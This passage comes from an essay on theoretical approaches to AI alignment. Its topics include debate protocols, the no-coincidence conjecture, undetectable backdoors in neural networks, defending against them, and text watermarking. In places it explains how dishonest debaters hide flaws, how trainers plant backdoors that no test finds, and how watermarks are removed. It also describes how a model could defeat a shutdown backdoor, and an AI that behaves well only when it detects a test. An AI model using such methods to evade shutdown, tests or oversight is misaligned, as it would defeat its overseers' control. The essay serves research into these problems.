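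Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". The game works with a human judge only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a question for experiments.

### Lies that neither player can locate

The theorem assumes that Bob can always tell which half is false. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest player can exploit this. Suppose N is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims N is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor of N. A fast test shows both players that N is composite, so they know one of these claims is false. But Bob would have to factor N to find out which one, so he can only guess, and Alice will probably win.

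Alignment researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also turned up in experiments with human debaters, so it doesn't depend on cryptography.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proposed a first repair in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Alice must write out the whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge, and Bob points to a wrong step. Finding a wrong step now takes Bob no longer than checking the argument, so an honest player can win in polynomial time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the version for computations with random steps. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, and Bob may stop the debate to challenge that number. The judge then settles only the challenged step.

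This saves human time but not machine time. The judge may need just one human answer, but if an argument has ten levels and each claim rests on ten others, Alice has to write out 10¹⁰ steps. The 2018 game avoided this by following a single path through the argument.

### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to single paths but gave Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error. The protocol measures this error against Bob's own estimates in the next round and, at the end, against a human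 answer.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice will usually pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points, so the reward is small. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about 1 point.

But Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true, and an honest Alice would then earn just as little. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend too much on any single subclaim. It requires ρ-stability, which means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, even if the errors are correlated in the worst possible way. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10, because if one subclaim chosen at random is wrong,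 each has only a 1/10 chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion always changes.

A conclusion that rests on a majority can be more stable. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, 50 of those 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. It stays at 4 for any number of studies if two-thirds of them find that the drug works.

The main theorem has two parts, for an argument with d levels.

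- If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument, Alice's expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice might use, some strategy for Bob limits Alice's average payoff to the fraction of questions that Alice answers correctly, times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. This holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable.

So if almost every question has a stable argument, Alice does best by answering almost every question correctly. The result applies to an equilibrium in which Alice chooses her strategy first and Bob responds to it.

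Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's by a factor that includes q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, this term is about 10¹⁰. The proof constructs Bob's estimates by repeatedly finding a way for Alice to exploit them and adjusting them to prevent it. Nobody could run this construction, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but training still has to find one.

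The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities, while the argument depends on the overall probability of each subclaim. Three other theorists, Lijie Chen at Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at the University of Texas, found and fixed the error. The corrected version of July 2026 adds them as coauthors.

### A tool from query complexity

The same three theorists and Jonah Brown-Cohen soon found a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, noticed that ρ is the same as fractional block sensitivity, which theorists already used to study how many bits an algorithm must read. It is the smallest total weight one can assign to the subclaims so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. Scott Aaronson studied an equivalent quantity in 2008 in work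 on quantum queries, and the fractional certificates in the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture are weights of the same kind.

In the new protocol, Alice loses at once if Bob shows that ρ is too large. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. In the drug example, at least 50 of the 200 studies Alice relies on must then be wrong, so a randomly chosen study is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

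Over d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is about one in a thousand, so Bob would catch a false claim at least once in 3,000 debates about 95% of the time. If each claim depends on 99 others, checking everything would take almost 10¹⁰ human answers. Honesty is now each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average.

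Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. The proof resembles the proof that quantum search needs about √N queries. A checker that asks few questions must neglect some set of answers that would change the conclusion, so an adversary can change those answers and probably go unnoticed. A much better protocol would have to use some structure in human judgment. The methods behind IP = PSPACE use structure, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of a human judge.

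Chen, Kalai and Xi found that under similar assumptions the second player may be unnecessary. They object that debate requires two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. Their protocols use a single prover and apply to computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change, so the verifier can check a random sample of the answers.

### What experiments have found

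*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test with people, which recruited 507 participants for five experiments. They chose between two statements on a subject few people know, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three arguments of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy didn't improve.

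The debates corrected many false beliefs but still left the judges wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Groups that used weighted voting did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

These debaters had no training in debate, whereas the theory is about players who have learned to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Neither the judge nor the training used the correct answers. When the judge only rated solutions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined with further training.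 When the model also learned to criticize its own solutions in a second role, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The result depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless the rules prevent it.

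Debate also needs a critic who knows something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In earlier studies, debate worked best when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see, and results were mixed otherwise.

The first experiment, in the 2018 paper, used images of handwritten digits. The players saw the whole image, and the judge was a small neural network that saw only the pixels they revealed. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the players took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. But the players couldn't lie about the pixels, so this was a much easier setting than a debate in words.

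### Problems for a complexity theorist

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also funds alignment research, tries to turn gaps in alignment proposals into what it describes as well-defined subproblems within existing fields. Its list for complexity theorists, *Computational Complexity Theory*, includes ten problems about debate.

One open problem is to reduce the computation Bob's strategy needs in prover-estimator debate, or to prove that it can't be reduced. That computation includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, because the strategy stores a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. To work on this problem, a theorist needs to know about circuits, online gradient descent (a standard optimization method), and the paper's definitions, but not how a neural network works.

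Another question is whether arguments have a counterpart of the threshold theorem, which deals with faulty gates, so that someone could turn an argument that fails if any step is wrong into a stable one. Anyone who knows error correction could start on the formal version. The institute wants a version for arguments in ordinary language, which is harder because it isn't clear what a redundant copy of an argument would be. Asking the same question twice doesn't help if both answers contain the same mistake.

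A third problem is to restore counterarguments, which prover-estimator debate leaves out. Techniques from multi-prover interactive proofs might help, so the problem would suit someone who knows the work that led to MIP* = RE.

Such problems can change quickly. The list still uses the definition of stability from before the correction, so a newcomer who started from the list alone would use the wrong condition.

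Theorists have also raised new questions about debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how many bits of a debate a judge must read, and connects the answer to lower bounds on circuit size, a central open problem in complexity theory. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether a player can prove a claim while keeping the evidence secret, and extends an impossibility result to debates in which the honest opponent is efficient.

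### Aaronson's objection

Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022 partly to work on such questions. A few years later, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk at the UK institute's workshop, he pointed out that theorems like IP = PSPACE start from a formal statement to verify. Nobody knows how to state mathematically that an AI system will treat people well and carry out their wishes, and he suggests that finding such a statement may be about 90% of the problem.

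Treating human judgment as an oracle is a partial answer. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the formal statement is roughly that a person would approve a piece of work if they followed certain instructions and answered every small question along the way. Nobody has to define what the person values. For a legal contract, the small questions might be whether each clause is clear and whether it contradicts another.

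This makes the theorems possible but leaves much of Aaronson's problem unsolved. Someone has to write the instructions, and the small questions have to add up to what people want. That is plausible for a contract, but much less so for predicting whether an AI system will behave well in situations nobody has foreseen. Each debate also covers only one piece of work, and a system that wins its debates in training may act differently later.

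Supporters of debate accept that it isn't enough on its own to show that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could support such an argument. According to UK AISI's summary of the paper, developers would also need to solve the obfuscated arguments problem, obtain good human input and make sure that training explores enough possible behavior. Even then, they would have to keep training the system while people use it, and the argument would cover only low-stakes uses.

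### When the judge is wrong

The theorems assume that the oracle's answers are correct. Random mistakes can be reduced by having several people answer the same question and vote. Voting doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake, and shared mistakes are more dangerous in a debate than in an ordinary survey, because a player can steer the debate toward them. For example, many people think 51 is prime. If the judge is one of them, Alice can win the debate about primes with the false count of 19 by choosing 51 as the extra prime.

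Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work that shows systematic errors can let a dishonest player win and suggests diverse juries as a remedy. Their own results give some support for diverse juries. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. In diverse groups, the reverse happened.

Stability doesn't solve the problem either. If 50 of the 200 studies share a flaw that nobody can recognize, Bob can choose one of them and still lose. Correlated errors threaten quantum error correction for a similar reason, but physicists can measure how often they occur. Researchers can measure shared human errors only on questions they already know the answers to, which excludes the questions debate is meant for.

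### Debate and the four conditions

Debate is nearly as self-contained as the circuit model. The rules fit on a page, and cryptographers and complexity theorists have proved new results about them using tools from their own fields. These results can also be checked without running any AI system. Outsiders found the mistake in the main theorem by reading the proof, though a corrected version took about a year to appear.

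Debate is less robust than BQP. Limiting the players' computing power, which is much more realistic than leaving it unlimited, made the original protocol fail and forced researchers to restrict the kinds of argument debate can handle. The quantity ρ may be more durable, since it appears in two different protocols and in a matching lower bound.

The debate model is weakest in how faithfully it describes human judges. Computer scientists could rely on physicists for the rules of quantum mechanics, but no field can supply equally settled rules for how people judge arguments. Researchers could instead try to make the judges fit the model, as engineers did with logic gates. Word limits, weighted votes and diverse juries are early attempts at this, but nobody has shown that they make human judges behave enough like the oracle in the theorems.

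## Questions about neural networks stated as complexity theory

The judge in a debate depends on what the players choose to say. Developers also have a system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and might be able to predict its behavior from them. In his talk to the UK institute's workshop, Aaronson asks what someone can learn from a network's weights in polynomial time that they couldn't learn just by running it.

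A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to every entry. One common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. Networks can simulate Boolean circuits, so it is NP-hard to decide whether some input makes a given network output 1. Cryptographers also know ways to scramble a program so that reading it reveals little more than running it does. An efficient method that answers every question about every network is therefore unlikely to exist, so theorists have looked for less demanding questions.

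### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, applies this idea to neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights, and ARC wants to explain this from the network's structure.

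The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which reads a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

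- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

For n = 20, the circuit acts on 60 bits, and about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If C behaves like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. A typical circuit therefore has about a million inputs that do this, and the probability of having none is e^(−2²⁰), or about 10^(−455,000). For this n, ARC's suggested recipe for random circuits uses 400 layers of 20 three-bit gates. It can produce fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits, so one wouldn't expect any of them to have property P by chance.

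Some circuits do have property P. For example, if C applies NOT to every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. That explanation takes one sentence, and the conjecture is that every circuit with property P has an explanation of manageable length.

ARC first asked why a circuit with a single output bit might always output 1. But many ordinary, irreversible random circuits give the same output for every input, so such a circuit isn't surprising. V could also do without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Random tests don't help in the final version, because only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs shows that a circuit lacks property P.

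The advice doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n at random. Whether the output ends in zeros then depends only on the middle n bits, which have 2ⁿ possible values, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving such an output. The circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. Advice that points out this structure makes property P unsurprising. V is allowed to accept all circuits with this structure, including those that lack the property, because such circuits are extremely rare among random ones.

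If the conjecture required V never to accept a circuit without property P, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. Any ordinary circuit D with n inputs and one output can be turned into a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z. The reversible circuit leaves all three strings unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. A string z of zeros stays that way only when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. If V made no errors, the advice it accepts would therefore serve as a short proof that a logical formula has no solution, and every such formula would have one.

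### What a proof or a refutation would mean

If the conjecture is true, very unlikely behavior in a circuit always comes with structure that someone could point out. That would support ARC's main aim, which is to explain neural networks. If it is false, some circuits behave in very unlikely ways for no reason that anyone could state briefly, and trained networks might too. ARC writes that a refutation might make it lose faith in its approach and change direction.

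Even if the conjecture were proved, the advice might exist without anyone being able to find it. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues study how to disguise a reversible circuit by making many small random changes that don't affect what it computes. Someone who saw only the final circuit might never discover why it has property P. But the advice could be the original circuit and a list of the changes, which V could check one by one, so this kind of disguise doesn't refute the conjecture.

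There is little evidence either way. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reports that small circuits with property P had very obvious structure in ARC's experiments, but small circuits have little room for hidden structure. Aaronson is skeptical and suspects that the reason a network has such a property may usually be inscrutable. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. Theorists might still find a particular V that convinces them.

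The conjecture has attracted at least one newcomer, Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist who left an assistant professorship to do independent research. He showed in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

### Which random networks make sense

Aaronson describes a version for neural networks, which are very different from reversible circuits. A network with random weights takes 2n bits and outputs n numbers. If all n numbers are negative, the output stands for a catastrophe, and the network has the rare property if no input produces such an output. Each of the 4ⁿ inputs has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing one, so the probability that none does is again about e^(−2ⁿ).

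This calculation assumes that the outputs for different inputs are almost independent. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows that, in very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs become nearly independent as layers are added if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero. John Dunbar was an undergraduate at the time. The activation function's mean is its average value when its input comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

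ReLU fails this test because it never outputs a negative number, so its mean is 1/√(2π), about 0.4. A correlation of 0.5 between two inputs rises to 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two, and approaches 1 with more layers. A deep random network then gives almost the same output for every input, so almost every such network has the "rare" property and there is nothing to explain. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes it pass the test, and the correlation then falls from 0.5 to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and approaches 0. Tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, also passes.

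In the proof, Dunbar and Aaronson write the correlation after a layer as a power series in the correlation before it. The constant term is proportional to the square of the mean, so uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated only if the mean is zero.

The result shows which networks the question makes sense for, but doesn't answer it. The theorem relies on an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the number of layers. It also guarantees less independence between outputs than theorists have proved for reversible circuits. The paper's statement of the conjecture needs a correction. It allows only n input bits, so a random network would have about one all-negative output on average, and about 37% of networks would have the property by chance. V couldn't accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks. Using 2n bits,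 as in Aaronson's talk, fixes this.

None of this applies directly to real models, because training makes their weights far from random. ARC hopes to combine an explanation of random networks with a description of the structure that training adds.

### A related conjecture that an AI disproved

Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of either version by early December 2026. Much of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) recent work concerns a related idea, the matching sampling principle. The principle is that for any computation on random inputs, some "mechanistic" method estimates the average output at least as well as sampling does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* notes that sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a million random tests would miss it 99.9% of the time.

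Winer (2026) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that a mechanistic method never assumes unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". This makes the whole principle hard to hand over to outside researchers, but Winer thinks academics from different fields could work on parts of it, each studying a type of computation they already understand.

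ARC tried to find a formal substitute for "mechanistic". The average squared error of an estimate from t random samples is proportional to 1/t, so the sum of these errors over t = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic method could always keep the corresponding sum finite. Had this been true, researchers could have searched for methods with this property without defining "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified in Lean.

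ARC's methods for several specific problems still work, including one for estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only a small setback for the matching sampling principle. But they had worked on the conjecture for about a person-year and now call that a strategic mistake, because AI systems would probably be able to solve such a formal problem soon. They have since put more effort into conceptual work.

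### Can a short digest replace a training run?

Besides a model's final weights, its developer can record the training data, the random choices made during training and every intermediate version. These records might help explain the final network, but keeping and studying all of them would take a lot of storage and computation. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope that an explanation of a network with a trillion parameters could have about a trillion parameters, and that researchers could learn it during training.

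Neyman asked whether a short digest of the training process could always replace the full record. In Aaronson's version, f is any polynomial-time function from n² bits to n bits. The input x stands for the training data and random choices, and f(x) stands for the trained model. Some properties depend only on f(x) but may be easy to compute only with x. Is there always an easily computed digest of x, with length proportional to n, that makes these properties easy to compute?

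Aaronson's candidate counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let N be a product of two large primes, and let f(x) be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N. The property to compute is the remainder when cˣ is divided by N, where c is some power of b. If c = bᵏ, this equals the remainder of f(x)ᵏ, so the property depends only on f(x). Someone who has x can compute the property directly, but someone who has only f(x) and doesn't know k has no obvious way to compute it.

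A short digest does exist. For example, let p = 3, q = 11 and N = 33, so that (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. The 20th power of any number that shares no factor with 33 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. Dividing x = 1,234 by 20 leaves 14, so 14 can replace x as the exponent for any such number. For example, 2¹²³⁴ and 2¹⁴ both leave a remainder of 16, and 17¹²³⁴ and 17¹⁴ both leave 31. With 1,000-bit primes, this would reduce a million-bit x to about 2,000 bits. But calculating the digest requires (p − 1)(q − 1), and anyone who knows that number and N can easily find p and q. Nobody knows how to calculate this digest, or another that works, without factoring N.

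The example fails if the digest may come from a quantum computer, because Shor's algorithm factors N. In the comments on the talk, Geoffroy Couteau proposed a version based on encryption that should resist quantum computers. Aaronson liked it, but objected that somebody has to supply an encrypted key without revealing the key, and it is unclear what this would correspond to in training.

Even a proven counterexample would only show that no digest works for every f. Training a neural network is unlike raising numbers to powers modulo N, and it may well have a digest.

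### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone who knows a secret control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some kinds of model, a dishonest company hired to train one can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

If the client can only run the model, standard cryptography is enough to hide the tampering. The model can check each input for a valid digital signature and change its answer when it finds one. Only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures, so the client's tests won't include one. A client who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The harder theorems cover this case for two kinds of network with one hidden layer. For the first kind, the trainer follows the normal algorithm on the real data and tampers only with its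 random numbers. Detecting this would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

A backdoor is useful only if it lets its owner do something that others can't, and the 2022 paper doesn't establish this for the networks whose weights are visible. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn later noticed a problem with one of the two constructions: people without the secret can efficiently manipulate the model even better than the person who has it. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor is still correct.

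Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that avoids this problem and works for networks with many layers. It lets the trainer make a large change to any input while barely changing the output. The first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m. In the simplest case, m is 1 and the layer adds up 100 inputs with random weights. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to put a plus or minus sign on each weight, and some of them make the signed weights add up to a number extremely close to 0, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one of the best. The trainer can get one by choosing the signs first and then drawing random weights that nearly cancel with those signs.

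Suppose n is 100 times m. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an examiner with unlimited computing power could correctly tell a backdoored network from a clean one at most about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The trainer's advantage over everyone else is on the order of 2¹⁰⁰, divided by much smaller factors. The proof that others can't match the trainer assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as Mahadev's protocol does.

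These theorems apply only to networks whose random first layer stays fixed during training and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on a small network that processes pictures of clothing, but today's large language models don't meet these conditions. An earlier construction by other researchers covers some language models, but it is far too slow to use, and even its honest models have to contain scrambled circuits.

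Aaronson points out that developers could also use backdoors for safety, by hiding a shutdown command that the model itself couldn't find in its weights. But the model might still get around the command by adding a program that blocks anything resembling a shutdown, or by training a second model without the backdoor. Nobody has a good definition of a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up some of its abilities.

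### When is defense possible?

In 2024 Christiano and three colleagues at ARC defined defense against backdoors as a game. An attacker changes a function's value at a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. A defender receives the changed function and an input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger. A class of functions is efficiently defendable if the defender can usually succeed in polynomial time.

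Christiano and colleagues proved that the definition is connected to learning, though it doesn't mention it. A class of functions is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can usually find a good approximation to any function in it from random examples. If the algorithm is efficient, the defender can use it to relearn the function, then compare the original's answer on the suspicious input with the relearned version's. Christiano and colleagues also showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, no one can efficiently defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

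People who buy a large model usually can't afford to retrain it, so they need a defense that is easier than learning. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* lists as an open problem finding a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. Defendability also requires the trigger to be random, which matters in practice because a real attacker would choose it deliberately.

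The institute also asks for a way to plant undetectable backdoors that needs less special structure than the 2022 constructions. Bogdanov and colleagues partly answer this, but for a different kind of backdoor. These questions are now taught at universities. In April 2026, Vafa gave a guest lecture on defending against backdoors to a class at MIT (*Backdoors in ML*, 2026).

### Watermarks in generated text

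Theorists have had more practical success with watermarking, which marks a language model's output so that someone with a secret key can recognize it. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program then chooses one at random according to those probabilities. While at OpenAI, Aaronson proposed replacing the random numbers used for this choice with pseudorandom ones calculated from the key and the preceding tokens. Someone with the key can recalculate these numbers and check whether they match the text, but people without it can't efficiently distinguish them from random numbers.

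The program gives each possible token i a pseudorandom number rᵢ between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the token's probability. If the numbers were truly random, this rule would pick each token with probability exactly pᵢ, as ordinary sampling does. The watermark therefore doesn't make the text worse.

Suppose two tokens each have probability 1/2. The rule picks the one with the larger number, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3. In text from another source, the tokens' numbers average 1/2. Over 100 such choices, that average has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a detector can easily tell 0.67 from 0.5. But if the next token is certain, as when a model recites the alphabet, there is no choice to make and the rule can't leave a watermark.

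In this scheme, the same few preceding tokens always lead to the same numbers, so someone who asks the same question many times may notice a pattern. In 2023 Christ, Gunn and Or Zamir defined a stricter standard, under which nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish the watermarked model from the original, however they question it. They also constructed a scheme that meets this standard under an ordinary cryptographic assumption. The same year, Boaz Barak and colleagues found that if an attacker can make small random changes to a text and judge whether it is still good, then under fairly mild assumptions, enough changes will remove any watermark.

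OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's scheme, partly because it worried about losing customers to a competitor. According to Aaronson, Google uses a very similar method in Gemini as part of a system called SynthID. In late 2025, people still had to apply to Google to use the detector, and few got access. Students can remove a watermark by asking for an essay in French and running it through a translator. Aaronson would like to watermark the ideas in a text instead of the words, but theorists haven't settled how to define such a watermark.

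### How the problems score on the four conditions

Of these formal problems, watermarking most closely matches real language models, because they output a list of probabilities, as the problem assumes. A theorist can start from that list without knowing how the network produced it, much as a programmer can start from qubits. How closely the other problems match real networks depends on what training does to a network, and there is no settled theory of that.

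| Problem | Self-contained | Faithful | Robust | Checkable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-coincidence conjecture | Yes. The circuit version fits in a paragraph. | Unknown. Neither random circuits nor random weights resemble a trained network. | Partly. ARC doubts that the exact recipe for random circuits matters, but the activation function does. | Partly. Others could check a refutation, but a proof may be impossible. |
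| Training digest | Yes. | Unknown. The question covers every efficient function, not just training. | Unclear. The candidate counterexample fails for quantum computers. | Yes, though proofs may need unproven assumptions about cryptography. |
| Backdoors and defendability | Mostly. The definitions are short, but most proofs need cryptography. | Only for restricted networks, or for triggers chosen at random. | Weak. The results depend on the type of network and on what counts as a useful backdoor. | Yes. Theorists found the gap in the 2022 work without testing any large model. |
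| Watermarking | Yes. | Yes for unedited text, but not after translation or heavy rewriting. | Yes. The scheme works with any language model whose next token is uncertain often enough. | Yes. Anyone can check the proofs, and anyone with the key can test a text. |

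## Whether alignment could build a shared model

Scott Aaronson began looking for problems like these when he joined OpenAI in 2022, and he now leads a group at the University of Texas that does the same. In his 2025 talk to the UK institute's workshop, he said he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment. He had "a collection of vignettes", separate problems on which theory had helped or plausibly could. His group had a three-year grant and was recruiting students but was short of questions, so he asked alignment researchers to send him some.

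Aaronson thinks almost all recent progress in alignment has come from trying things and measuring what works. He worries that a method nobody can explain may fail on a system much more capable than the ones researchers tested it on. Existing learning theory is little help here. Since the 1980s it has explained why a system that does well on random examples will also do well on further examples drawn in the same way. But suppose one AI system always behaves well, while another behaves well only when it detects a test. Both will pass every test the second system detects, so more tests of that kind won't tell them apart. Aaronson suggests that alignment can be seen as a problem of this kind, and there are few theorems about it.

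### Choosing the model is part of the research

Quantum computing started from laws that physicists had already settled, and the field lacked only a description of a computer based on those laws. The main descriptions turned out to be equally powerful, so it didn't matter much which one a newcomer learned.

Alignment researchers have no agreed rules to start from, and their models aren't interchangeable. Debate suits someone who thinks the main danger is that people can't judge an AI system's work. The no-coincidence conjecture suits someone who worries about rare behavior that tests would miss. A perfect debate protocol and a proof of the conjecture would solve different problems. To choose between such models, a researcher has to decide what is most likely to go wrong, and experts disagree about that.

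They also disagree about how hard the whole problem is. In an August 2026 debate, which gustaf (2026) published as *Transcript*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligent AI is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI safety via debate, indicated that he strongly disagreed.

A model can also become faithful because engineers build systems to match it, as they did with logic gates. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), hope to do this for AI. They compare AI safety today to early encryption, when people kept breaking and patching ad hoc codes. Cryptographers then defined exactly what "secure" should mean and invented tools that met the definition, such as digital signatures.

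Nobody designs a trained network's behavior step by step, the way a cryptographer designs a signature scheme. Privacy is a closer precedent for alignment than cryptography, because a formal definition of privacy turned out to work even for neural networks.

### How privacy got a definition

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that published statistics shouldn't let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned otherwise. In 2006 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed that useful statistics can't meet this standard. For example, if a survey shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that a man smokes learns something about his health, even if he wasn't in the survey.

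The same year Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a less ambitious standard, which became known as differential privacy. It requires the published result to be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data are included. Let A and B be databases that differ only in one person's record. A randomized method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

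Pr[M(A) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(B) is in S].

A survey technique from 1965 meets this definition. Each person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. One person's "yes" is weak evidence of their true answer, but if 40% of a large group say "yes", the true answer is yes for about 30% of them.

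The definition was also easy to build on. If an organization publishes two results with privacy levels ε₁ and ε₂, their combined level is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Theorists could therefore combine small private methods into larger ones, much as they combine efficient subroutines, without knowing what the data were about. Google began using differential privacy in its Chrome browser in 2014, Apple adopted it in 2016, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census.

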